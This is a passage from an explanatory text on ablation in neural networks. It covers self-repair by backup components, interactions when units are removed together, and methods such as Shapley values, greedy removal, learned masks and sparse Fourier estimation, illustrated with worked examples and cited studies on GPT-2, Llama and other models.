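If repair happens because a neuron stops opposing the head once the head is removed, a small ablation effect is not necessarily an underestimate. In the example with 1.0 and −0.7, the head and the neuron's reaction to it together added only 0.3 in the intact model, so the ablation effect correctly measures how much the output depends on the head. It does not show that the head and the neuron both make large contributions that mostly cancel.

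Whole layers counteract each other in a similar way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses the output of the layer before it. This happens in normal operation, and amplifying the earlier layer's output increases the reversal roughly in proportion. Removing that output can even make the next layer push in the direction of what is missing. GPT-2's attention heads show self-repair even though its layers don't show this pattern, so this can't be the only mechanism behind self-repair.

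Larger models do not necessarily repair more of the damage. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads that retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and compared Pythia models after removals that each took away a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. In the model with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, slightly more than the loss. In the model with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the loss remained. The smaller model's later heads normally suppressed the correct name by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the larger one, so it had much more suppression that could be lifted after the removal. The other heads also compensated less in the larger models. This result covers one task and one kind of component, but it is a reason not to assume that the extra redundancy of wide networks always makes large models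 more tolerant of damage.

Some repair may come from components that contribute little until something else fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined a similar name-retrieval task in GPT-2 small. In the intact model, the logit for the correct name is 2.57 higher than the logit for the wrong one. Removing the three main heads for the task changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as a unit with no role at all if researchers measure only activations, gradients and single removals before anything else is missing.

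Gong and colleagues measured each candidate head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and ranked the candidates by how much the effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, this method scored 0.941 at picking out the eight backups, while ordinary single ablation scored 0.603. They then removed the main heads again but fixed the outputs of the heads they had identified at their original values. The model's preference for the correct name fell sharply, which confirms that changes in these heads had been compensating for the removed ones.

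Ahmad and colleagues doubt that such heads are dormant. In the same model and task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed their straight-line rule, and all seven already opposed the signal before anything was removed. Gong and colleagues' proof applies to a perfectly dormant backup, so it doesn't rule out finding heads like these in the intact model. But ordinary single ablation did little better than chance at finding them.

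## What do single removals miss about groups of units?

Removing units one at a time can't show what happens when several of them are missing together. In the name-retrieval task in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads and their eight backups all at once. This did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each of the eleven heads alone.

### Three units, removed together

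The three-unit network shows where such extra damage can come from. Its output is min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, all three activations are 1, and the target is 1.3. The intact network's loss is 0, so the loss after a removal equals the ablation effect.

| Units removed | Output | Joint ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | min(1, 0 + 0) + 0.3 = 0.3 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | min(1, 0 + 1) + 0 = 1.0 | 0.09 |
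| 2 and 3 | min(1, 1 + 0) + 0 = 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | min(1, 0 + 0) + 0 = 0 | 1.69 |

Units 1 and 2 each had an ablation effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1.00, about eleven times that of removing unit 3.

Let E be the ablation effect of removing the units in brackets. The interaction of units i and j is the part of their joint effect that the two single effects don't account for:

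I(i, j) = E(i, j) − E(i) − E(j)

For units 1 and 2 this is 1.00 − 0 − 0 = 1.00. For units 1 and 3 it is 0.09 − 0 − 0.09 = 0, so those two don't interact.

The interaction of three units leaves out everything that single and paired removals already explain:

I(i, j, k) = E(i, j, k) − E(i, j) − E(i, k) − E(j, k) + E(i) + E(j) + E(k)

This calculation, called inclusion-exclusion, adds back the single effects because each unit belongs to two of the pairs, so subtracting the pair effects subtracts its single effect twice. In the example, it gives 1.69 − 1.00 − 0.09 − 0.09 + 0 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.60.

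Gong and colleagues write the joint effect of removing a group of any size as the sum of the single effects and all the interactions within the group. For the three units, this is 0.09 + 1.00 + 0.60 = 1.69, of which single removals reveal only 0.09.

The three-way interaction of 0.60 comes from squaring the error, since nothing in the network links unit 3 to the other two. Removing units 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 1.0, and removing unit 3 lowers it by 0.3, so removing all three gives a squared error of (1.0 + 0.3)² = 1.00 + 0.09 + 0.60. If one measures the change in output instead, the three-way interaction is 1.3 − 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 0. The interaction of units 1 and 2 is still 1.0, because the "min" in the network produces it.

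Common measures for language models can create interactions in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda note that most effects add up in logits, while probability depends on logits exponentially. Suppose the correct word leads its only rival by 4 logits, and two units contribute 2 each. The word's probability is 98%. Removing one unit lowers it by 10 percentage points, and removing both lowers it by 48, which is 28 more than the two single removals combined. In logits, there is no interaction. KL divergence grows with the square of a small disturbance, so two equal disturbances in the same direction produce four times the divergence of one, even if the units work independently. An interaction is good evidence about the network only if it is larger than the measure alone could produce.

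### More than the sum, or less

A positive interaction means that removing both units does more damage than the two single removals added together, and a negative one means that it does less. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the possibilities as logic gates. In the table, two inputs A and B feed a component, and the numbers show how much of its contribution to the output disappears.

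| Gate | Lose A | Lose B | Lose both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either input is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND: both inputs are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER: each input adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Single removals miss all the inputs of an OR gate. They find the inputs of AND gates and ADDERs, but can't tell the two apart.

Chen and colleagues looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small by sorting connections between components according to which of two procedures detected them. The first procedure corrupts an activation in a normal run, which exposes the inputs of an AND gate because corrupting either one breaks the gate. The second restores an activation in a corrupted run, which exposes the inputs of an OR gate because restoring either one is enough to make the gate work again. They classified connections detected by both procedures as ADDER connections.

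They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much harm as removing one, while for ADDER gates removing two did clearly more. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this partly follows from the sorting, since the first procedure would have found any connection whose loss mattered by itself. The OR connections nearly always came from components that earlier research had assigned the same function, as one would expect of backups.

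Negative interactions also occur in practice. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites a companion study of a model trained on single-cell data. That study used a sparse autoencoder to extract features, then removed pairs of them from the same biological pathway. The median joint effect was 74% of the sum of the single effects, and none of the 20 pairs exceeded the sum. The paper calls this redundancy because the effects of the two features overlap. But the word is also used when one unit can compensate for the loss of another, which makes the interaction positive, so "redundancy" alone doesn't tell readers which pattern a study found.

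### Too many combinations

With n units there are n single removals, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one.

| Network | Units | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-unit example | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| First hidden layer of the digit classifier | 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| All MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers of 14,336) | 458,752 | about 105 billion | a number with about 138,000 digits |

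At a thousand tests a second, testing every pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on a single prompt would take more than three years. Dai and colleagues point out that removing pairs or larger groups can reveal redundancy, but that the number of combinations soon requires too much computation.

Testing every pair of neurons could still miss the most important interaction. Qin and colleagues identified four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing any one of them adds at most 0.03 to the average loss per token (converted from the reported perplexities), any two at most 0.10 and any three at most 0.33, while removing all four adds 11.4. By inclusion and exclusion, more than 10 of that 11.4 comes from the four-way interaction.

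The practical options are to sample or estimate the combinations, or to choose a small group of units and test every subset. Six units have 64 subsets and twelve have 4,096.

### Pairs in the digit classifier

Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from the 20-unit first hidden layer of their digit classifier. They report that removing a pair did more harm than the two single removals combined, with the largest excess for units 4 and 16. They also looked for images that the network still classified correctly after losing either unit, but not after losing both. For units 12 and 19, these included more than half of all the 6s.

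Removing two units together can also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points, and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45. Removing both raised it by 5.16, which is 1.57 more than the sum.

Meyes and colleagues conclude that some pairs of units represent the same features, so that either unit can compensate for the loss of the other. That may be right, but accuracy can show the same result without any redundancy. Suppose the correct digit leads the runner-up by 3 points, and two units each add 2 points to that lead. Removing either unit leaves a lead of 1, and removing both puts the correct digit 1 point behind. The image is misclassified only when both are removed, even though their contributions just add together.

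The number of such images can also differ from the interaction in accuracy, because an image that the network gets wrong after all three removals contributes 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which offsets an image that it gets wrong only after the joint removal. The experiment shows that single removals can badly underestimate the harm from losing a pair, but it doesn't establish why.

### Twelve units whose effects nearly add up

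*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-unit group in small language models. It measured the difference between two logits, which avoids the distortions that accuracy and probability introduce.

Most of the experiments used questions that take two steps to answer. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then recall that Scar was the killer. Yavuz gave 12 units the activations they have on the simpler question of who the main character is. Across three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion weights, the intermediate answer, such as Simba, then scored higher than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Making the same change to 12 random units, drawn once per question, never had this effect.

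Only 22 of the 2,112 pairs had interactions above Yavuz's threshold. Adding up the single effects predicted the effects of larger subsets well, though the actual effects were on average around a fifth smaller than the sum. Yavuz chose units with large measured or estimated individual effects, which favoured this result. Yavuz acknowledges that this selection could miss units that matter only in combination.

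Removing part of the group was usually enough to change a model's answer. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four units in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, there were two subsets with no unit in common, and removing either one changed the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer initially led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. It is plausible, though, because many different subsets can overturn a small lead.

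The effects of removing units can be additive even if the group does nothing specific to the question. In a separate test with ten questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected units cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, and no pair interacted beyond the threshold. But replacing the same units' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them seems to have removed a nearly constant signal rather than information about a particular city.

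### Necessary groups and sufficient groups

A group is necessary for a behaviour if removing it disrupts the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the other units under test are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

In the three-unit network, units 1 and 3 are sufficient to produce the full output of 1.3, and so are units 2 and 3. Neither unit 1 nor unit 2 is necessary, but the pair is, because removing both lowers the output by 1.0. In an AND gate, by contrast, each input is necessary and neither is sufficient alone.

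*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a classifier that uses 9,216 units of the language model BERT to recognise text from six AI text generators. A selected set of units was sufficient for the task, but fixing those units at their means hardly lowered the full classifier's accuracy for five of the generators and lowered it by about 1 percentage point for the sixth. The paper attributes this to thousands of other units that carry overlapping information.

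A set of units can matter even when removing any one of them does little harm. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a language model with units that perform logical operations. Disabling a unit that distinguishes function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, in which KL divergence and loss are usually measured. Removing the whole block of units did more harm than the sum of the single removals. The paper's explanation is that training had spread each feature over many units.

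### Finding groups in Llama-3.1-8B

Researchers found the groups described so far by starting with a chosen task. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues published a method for finding groups, which they call neuron communities, without first deciding what the groups should do.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus a smaller set of targeted examples. To quickly estimate each unit's influence on a prompt, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log probability. They kept the five highest-scoring units in each of the first 30 layers.

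Next, Shilov and colleagues built a graph that links two units if both were on the list for the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An algorithm divided the graph into closely linked groups at six settings, from coarse to fine. They excluded 17 "always on" units, which were among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts, and kept groups of up to 128 units.

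A link in the graph shows only that two units tend to be influential together. Three tests, run on about ten million new prompts, measure whether a group matters. Each test applies to a chosen set of layers and measures the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

| Test | Units set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
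| Sufficiency | All MLP units except the group and the always-on units | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP units except the always-on units | At least 0.7 |

Without the layer test, a group of units could look sufficient for a trivial reason. If the MLP units in some layers made no difference to a prediction, removing nearly all of them would do no harm, so any group left in place would look sufficient.

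On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one group passed all three tests for at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for sets of at least four layers and 3.3% for sets of at least twelve. A group that passes is a partial explanation, because it accounts for what the MLP units in certain layers contribute while the attention heads and the remaining layers keep working normally.

With thousands of groups and many possible sets of layers, some groups will pass by luck. As a baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled units between groups within each layer, keeping the size of every group and how often each unit appears. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which units belong together, but the 10.3% should be compared with the coverage expected by chance rather than with zero. The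 other nine-tenths of prompts may depend on larger sets of units, or on small groups that the method failed to find.

Many groups have narrow functions. According to another language model's labels, 42.3% of them complete common phrases such as "each other". Grammatical groups are only 2.9% of the total but account for 15.3% of the prompts covered by labelled groups, because grammar comes up often. One set of nine units controls whether the model predicts "is" or "are" after "there". Without these units, the model predicts "is" instead of "are" in one of Shilov and colleagues' examples, a sentence about ten cards in five envelopes.

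### The six units behind "an"

The six units whose removal disrupts predictions after "an" form one of these groups. They promote words that begin with a vowel, and there is one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The full group passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an".

Shilov and colleagues also tested the six units on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Keeping only these six and four always-on units, out of the 86,016 MLP units in the six layers, gave a median KL divergence of 0.053. Removing all but the always-on units gave 3.15, which is less than the 4.99 from removing only the six. The remaining units apparently increase the divergence when the six are missing, perhaps because they raise the probability of words that the six normally suppress.

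To see how the six units work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the group had passed. They had already removed every other MLP unit in those layers except the always-on ones. The table identifies each unit by its layer.

| Units removed from the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
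| All except 14 | 0.68 |
| All except 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Of the six units, the one in layer 14 is the strongest by itself. Keeping only that unit prevents most of the damage, and adding the unit in layer 5 restores the prediction almost completely. Yet removing only the layer-14 unit makes hardly any difference. Even keeping only the units in layers 5 and 12 limits the divergence to about 0.2.

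Removing the units in layers 5 and 14 together raises the divergence by 0.59, although removing either alone raises it by no more than about 0.01. KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance, which by itself would be expected to produce a joint increase of roughly 0.04, so most of the joint effect is probably a real interaction. Shilov and colleagues describe it as redundant voting, in which the units support the same outcome with unequal strength and can partly replace one another.

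Because these tests began with a heavily reduced network, they don't measure what each single loss would do in the intact model. The units missing from the reduced network might provide further backup, making a single loss even less noticeable, or they might add to the harm, as they seem to when all six units are gone. The results establish only that, within the reduced network, the group is necessary even though no individual unit in it is.

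Other groups depend heavily on one member. Seven units in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one example, the intact model repeats "Delta" from the filename "Delta.exe", but without the group it predicts "location". When Shilov and colleagues tested subsets of this group in the same reduced setting, removing one unit in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

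Both groups pass the necessity test as wholes, so that test can't distinguish a group with one indispensable unit from a group with none. Removing units one at a time does distinguish them, but on its own it would have suggested that all six units behind "an" could be removed.

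## How can groups be measured without trying every combination?

Researchers avoid testing every subset of units by either testing a sample of subsets or making an assumption about the network that lets them skip most subsets.

### Averaging over every order of removal

Suppose an experimenter removes all the units one after another and records how much each removal adds to the damage so far. The results depend on the order, because a unit does more harm if its partner has already gone. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. For ablation it becomes

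φ_i = average over all orders of [E(units removed before i, and i) − E(units removed before i)]

where E is the joint ablation effect. The three-unit network has six possible orders.

| Order of removal | Added by unit 1 | Added by unit 2 | Added by unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 0.09 |
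| 3, 2, 1 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Effect of removing it alone | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The Shapley values reverse the ranking given by single removals, and they add up to 1.69, the effect of removing all three.

A unit's Shapley value can also be calculated by adding its single effect to an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. Unit 1 gets 0 + 1.00/2 + 0.60/3 = 0.70, and unit 3 gets 0.09 + 0.60/3 = 0.29.

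In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) justify dividing the total this way with three conditions. A unit that doesn't change the performance of any subset gets zero. Two units that are interchangeable in every subset get the same value. If the performance measure is the sum of two others, such as accuracy on two test images, a unit's value is the sum of its values under each. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions and add up to the total.

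Sharing interactions equally loses some information. Each input of an OR gate has a single effect of 0 and gets half of an interaction of +1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Each input of an AND gate has a single effect of 1 and gets half of an interaction of −1, so its Shapley value is also 0.5, even though only the OR gate can lose one input without harm.

### Sampling the orders

Exact Shapley values require the result for every subset, so using them doesn't by itself reduce the number of measurements. Neuroscientists faced this problem with real lesions. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan et al., 2004) proposed Shapley values for experiments that disable several parts of a nervous system at once. When results for some combinations are missing, the method predicts them with a statistical model trained on the available results.

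Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied this method to the worm *C. elegans*, which finds food by following chemicals. Earlier researchers had used a laser to destroy 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variance in results left out of its training, depending on the chemical. One pair of neurons contributed most for all the chemicals. Another had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms found the chemical better without it.

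Kaufman and colleagues point out that errors in the individual predictions tend to cancel in the average if they aren't biased in one direction. Predictions for redundant parts may be biased, because a model trained on many single removals and few joint ones is likely to underestimate the harm from removing both members of a redundant pair.

Any combination of units in an artificial network can be tested directly, so its effect doesn't have to be predicted. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. It has 17,216 feature maps, and the number of possible subsets has 5,183 digits. They put the feature maps in a random order, fixed them one after another at their mean activations, and recorded how much accuracy fell at each step. Each feature map's average contribution over many random orders approaches its Shapley value as the number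 of orders grows.

Two shortcuts made this practical. Removing about 10% of the units at random destroyed the network's accuracy, so Ghorbani and Zou stopped removing units in each order when accuracy fell below a threshold and counted every later contribution as zero. This cut the computation about tenfold. They also needed to identify only the 100 most important units, so they kept a confidence interval for each unit and continued sampling only those whose interval still included the cut-off for the top 100. In a smaller network, this took 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.988.

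For Inception-v3, the calculation used 3,000 random orders and took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the ten units with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random units made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for units that mattered to one class, such as zebras or carousels, after excluding the 20% of units that contributed most to overall accuracy. In the four classes they show, removing the units with the highest Shapley values harmed the class more than removing the units with the largest single ablation effects. They had only 25 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 4 percentage points. This comparison still matters most here, because Shapley values are worth the extra computation only if they identify better groups than single removals do.

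Negative values can also be useful. A network that classified faces by gender was right on only 54.7% of black women's faces in a test set balanced by race and gender. Removing the units with the most negative values for accuracy on that set raised this accuracy to 81.9%, with no retraining and only a small drop in performance on the original data.

Early stopping can hide a large interaction. Suppose that losing any of four units is harmless unless all four are missing, as with the ones Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B. Suppose also that removing units in random order breaks the network once a tenth of them are gone. All four units will be in that first tenth in only about one order in 10,000, so an experimenter who tries 3,000 orders would probably never see the interaction.

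### Whose importance does the average describe?

A more basic objection to Shapley values is that they mostly measure a unit's importance in damaged networks, which nobody uses. They average the effect of removing a unit at every position in a random removal order, so in Inception-v3 its removal from the intact network gets only 1/17,216 of the weight. Once about a tenth of the units have been removed, there is little accuracy left to lose, so almost all of a unit's score comes from networks that still work but have typically lost several hundred other units at random. A unit that is useful only in these damaged networks still gets credit.

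In the three-unit network, for example, units 1 and 2 could both be active, with the "min" discarding the surplus. Or unit 1 could be active while unit 2 stays inactive unless unit 1 is removed. Removals give the same results in both cases, so the Shapley values are the same too. Only the activations in the intact network distinguish a contributing unit from an inactive backup.

The Inception-v3 results partly answer this objection. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the top 20 units from the intact network, its accuracy collapsed, so averaging over damaged networks did identify a set of units that the intact network needs. The result is weaker evidence about the thousands of lower-ranked units, where a small value could mean that a unit contributes a little to the intact network or that it contributes only occasionally in damaged ones.

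Another method averages over weakened inputs instead of damaged networks. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) fade an image in from black and add up how much of the change in the output passes through a given unit across the steps. They call this total the unit's conductance. If all three activations in the three-unit network rise together from 0 to 1, units 1 and 2 raise the output until each reaches 0.5 and the sum inside the "min" reaches 1, after which they add nothing. Their conductances are 0.5 each, and unit 3's is 0.3. These equal the Shapley values for the change in output here, but the two methods can disagree in other cases.

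To test the score, Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked units for each of 100 images and removed the highest-scoring ones together. They had to remove an average of 3.7 of the network's 5,484 feature maps to change the predicted label, and more than ten for only three images.

Ghorbani and Zou compared conductance with Shapley values on Inception-v3. They had to remove about twice as many units when ranking them by conductance to do similar damage. Removing the top 20 units for the carousel class left accuracy on that class at 40% with conductance and 8% with Shapley values. The two calculations took about the same amount of computation. These results favour Shapley values, but Ghorbani and Zou had proposed using them for this purpose, and they tested both methods by removing units, the effect of which is what Shapley values measure.

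### Removing the best candidate at each step

Greedy removal is a simpler method in which the experimenter tests every unit, removes the one with the best score, and repeats with the remaining units. Choosing k units out of n takes roughly k × n tests, which made it feasible for Zhou and colleagues to search for units that matter to a class of scene. A faster version tests each component once and permanently deletes it if the damage stays below a threshold, so it needs only n tests. ACDC, an automated method that Shilov and colleagues cite, uses this approach to look for connections that a behaviour doesn't need.

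Greedy removal can fail when units are redundant, because it builds a group one unit at a time and takes the best single step each time. Suppose we want the two most damaging removals in the three-unit network. The search removes unit 3 first, because it is the only unit with an effect by itself. Removing unit 1 or unit 2 then adds nothing, so the search ends with a joint effect of 0.09. It misses the most damaging pair, units 1 and 2, which has a joint effect of 1.00.

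Searching for harmless removals can also mislead, by making one of two identical units look essential and the other useless. If the search tries unit 1 first, it deletes it because the removal does no harm. Unit 2's ablation effect then jumps from 0 to 1.00, so the search keeps unit 2. The resulting smaller network is correct, but starting with unit 2 would have swapped the units' roles. The jump is a sign of redundancy, so recording the effects at every step is more useful than keeping only the final list. Gong and colleagues used the same sign to find backup heads.

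### Training a gate for every unit

Greedy search tests many separate removals, whereas a learned mask tries to find the whole group at once. Give each unit a gate g that multiplies its activation, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning removed. Trying all the settings of 0 and 1 is the original problem again. But if the gates can take any value in between, ordinary training can adjust them all together while the network's own weights stay fixed. A penalty discourages open gates:

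minimise: loss + λ × (sum of the gates)

A larger λ closes more of them. Each training step takes one forward and one backward run per example, however many units there are.

In the three-unit network, the quantity to minimise is

(min(1, g1 + g2) + 0.3 g3 − 1.3)² + λ(g1 + g2 + g3)

If λ is 0.2 and every gate starts at 1, closing gate 3 raises the loss by 0.09 but lowers the penalty by 0.2, so training closes it. Gates 1 and 2 can fall without affecting the output until their sum is 1, but lowering them further would raise the loss by more than it reduces the penalty. Training therefore removes unit 3 and keeps gates 1 and 2 at a combined value of 1, whereas ranking units by the effect of ablating each one alone would make unit 3 the first to keep.

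Any split with g1 + g2 = 1 is equally good. Since the two units are identical and their gates start at the same value, training leaves both gates at 0.5. But actually removing units requires setting each gate to 0 or 1. Rounding both gates down removes the pair and destroys the output, while rounding both up keeps a redundant unit.

A common remedy is to make the gates random during training. Each gate is fully open or fully closed on a given run, and training adjusts the probability that it is open. With gate 3 closed and gates 1 and 2 each open half the time, both are closed on a quarter of the runs, and the average loss is 0.49. If gate 1 is always open and gate 2 always closed, the penalty is the same but the loss is 0.09, so a definite choice is now better than the half-and-half solution.

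Even then, training finds one group that works but doesn't show whether another would have worked as well. Yavuz found that either of two separate sets of units could often change an answer, so a single mask can easily be misleading about which units are indispensable. The result also depends on λ and on the starting values. And a mask trained to keep the loss low may select units that can do the task in the reduced network but weren't doing it in the full one. Li and Janson had a similar concern about fitted constants.

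Masks are less suited to finding the most damaging group. With every gate at 1, closing gate 1 slightly doesn't change the output, because g1 + g2 is still above 1. Training adjusts the gates by following slopes, and the slope here is zero, so it misses units that can stand in for each other, just as removing one unit at a time does.

### Grouping the units before removing them

If units that work together also have correlated activations, an experimenter can group them by correlation and ablate each group as a whole. Measuring the correlations takes only one pass through the data. The number of pairs is still enormous, but comparing two stored lists of activations takes far less computation than running the network with two units removed. The number of ablation tests then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of possible combinations of units.

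Grouping units by correlated activity would put units 1 and 2 of the three-unit network together if they were active on the same inputs. It would fail to group a unit with its dormant backup, which is inactive whenever the unit is active. It can also group units that are related only in responding to the same text. For example, two units may both be active on French while one affects spelling and the other word order, and losing one would not make the other more important.

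Shilov and colleagues grouped units by how often they are influential on the same prompts, so the groups are closer to what the model uses. To check their influence score, they looked for units that earlier research had linked to arithmetic in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The 40 highest-scoring units in the layer included 17 of the 28 known units for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

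Because that score depends on the gradient, it is zero for a unit whose effect is completely saturated. Units 1 and 2 would not appear on any prompt's list of influential units, so the method could never group them. Saturation is rarely so complete in a real network, and the six units behind "an" show that the method can find units that compensate for one another. But we can't tell from the groups it finds how many completely saturated groups it missed.

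Another weakness is that each division of the graph puts every unit in exactly one group, even a unit that helps with both addition and dates. Shilov and colleagues partly avoid this by combining their six divisions. They report that the groups also change with the data used to build the graph.

### Assuming that few interactions are large

It is possible to estimate interactions without deciding in advance which units belong together, if most interactions are close to zero. The three-unit network has seven possible terms: three single effects, three pairs and one triple. Only three of them are not zero. Writing r = 1 for a removed unit and r = 0 for one that is present, its whole table of joint effects reduces to

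E = 0.09 r3 + 1.00 r1 r2 + 0.60 r1 r2 r3

When a network with many units has such a short formula, a moderate number of tests, each removing a random set of units, can be enough to recover it. Each test gives information about many terms because it removes many units at once.

Kaufman and colleagues used an early version of this idea on five yeast genes involved in DNA repair. The complete formula has 32 terms, but the six most important were enough to predict fairly accurately how well yeast survived after losing different genes. However, a short formula that predicts well can still omit a part that contributes. This one left out a gene whose Shapley value was 4% of the total, because the gene's contribution was spread over many small terms.

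*SPEX* (2025) recovers large interactions with a sparse Fourier transform. The transform's building blocks are patterns that are +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of the parts in a given set are missing. With 100 parts, it takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them, although there are more than 75 million possible groups of five. The original sparse Fourier algorithm failed on all the problems that *SPEX* considers and needed many modifications. *SPEX* leaves the theory of the modified version to later work, so the evidence for it is experimental.

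Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that if a large group interacts strongly, smaller groups within it have large terms too. They checked this by masking words and parts of images in two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and matching images with captions. When they took the groups with the largest terms and left out one member at a time, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest terms.

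One method runs the model on random subsets of parts and trains a series of small decision trees to predict the results, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A branch that tests for one part and then another can represent an interaction between them. The method then extracts the terms from the trees without running the model again.

This second assumption can still hold for redundant pairs such as units 1 and 2, which interact strongly. The Fourier terms are averages over all the subsets, and in half of those unit 2 is already missing, so removing unit 1 does harm. Unit 1 therefore has a large Fourier term of its own, even though removing it from the intact network does nothing.

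Butler and colleagues applied the method to the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time. They zeroed 5,000 random subsets of the heads and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. At 1.7 seconds a run, this took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep and tested those heads on 111 other questions. At each subset size they tried, and in early, middle and late layers, the chosen heads gave higher accuracy than heads chosen using single effects only or the best of 5,000 random subsets. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in later layers.

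Using interactions did better than using single effects alone, which is good evidence that the interactions were real enough to be useful, though the test was small and covered one subject. Some of the interactions may come from the threshold in accuracy rather than from the heads. The objection about damaged networks also applies here, because a random subset leaves out half the heads on average.

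The approach fails when the formula isn't short. In simulations where ten random groups of five interacted but no smaller groups did, the decision trees performed poorly. High redundancy is also a problem. If the network is harmed only when ten particular units are all missing, removing a random half of the network removes all ten in only about one test in 1,024. The effect is also spread over 1,024 equally small Fourier terms.

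The number of runs needed also limits these methods. For most of its tests, *ProxySPEX* uses between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs, or up to about 5,000 for 96 heads. By the same rule, explaining a single prompt using all the MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B would take 17 to 69 million runs. *SPEX* handles about a thousand parts, so it makes more sense to select a few hundred candidate units first.

### Why no method can promise the smallest group

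Each of these methods can miss the best group, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that any fast method always finds it. Suppose a network has six outputs to keep intact, and each needs at least one of the units that support it. Unit A supports outputs 1, 2 and 3, unit B supports 4, 5 and 6, and unit C supports 1, 2, 4 and 5. A method that starts with the unit supporting the most outputs chooses C, then still needs A for output 3 and B for output 6, even though A and B would have been enough on their own. Finding the smallest group that supports every output is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. No one knows a method that solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

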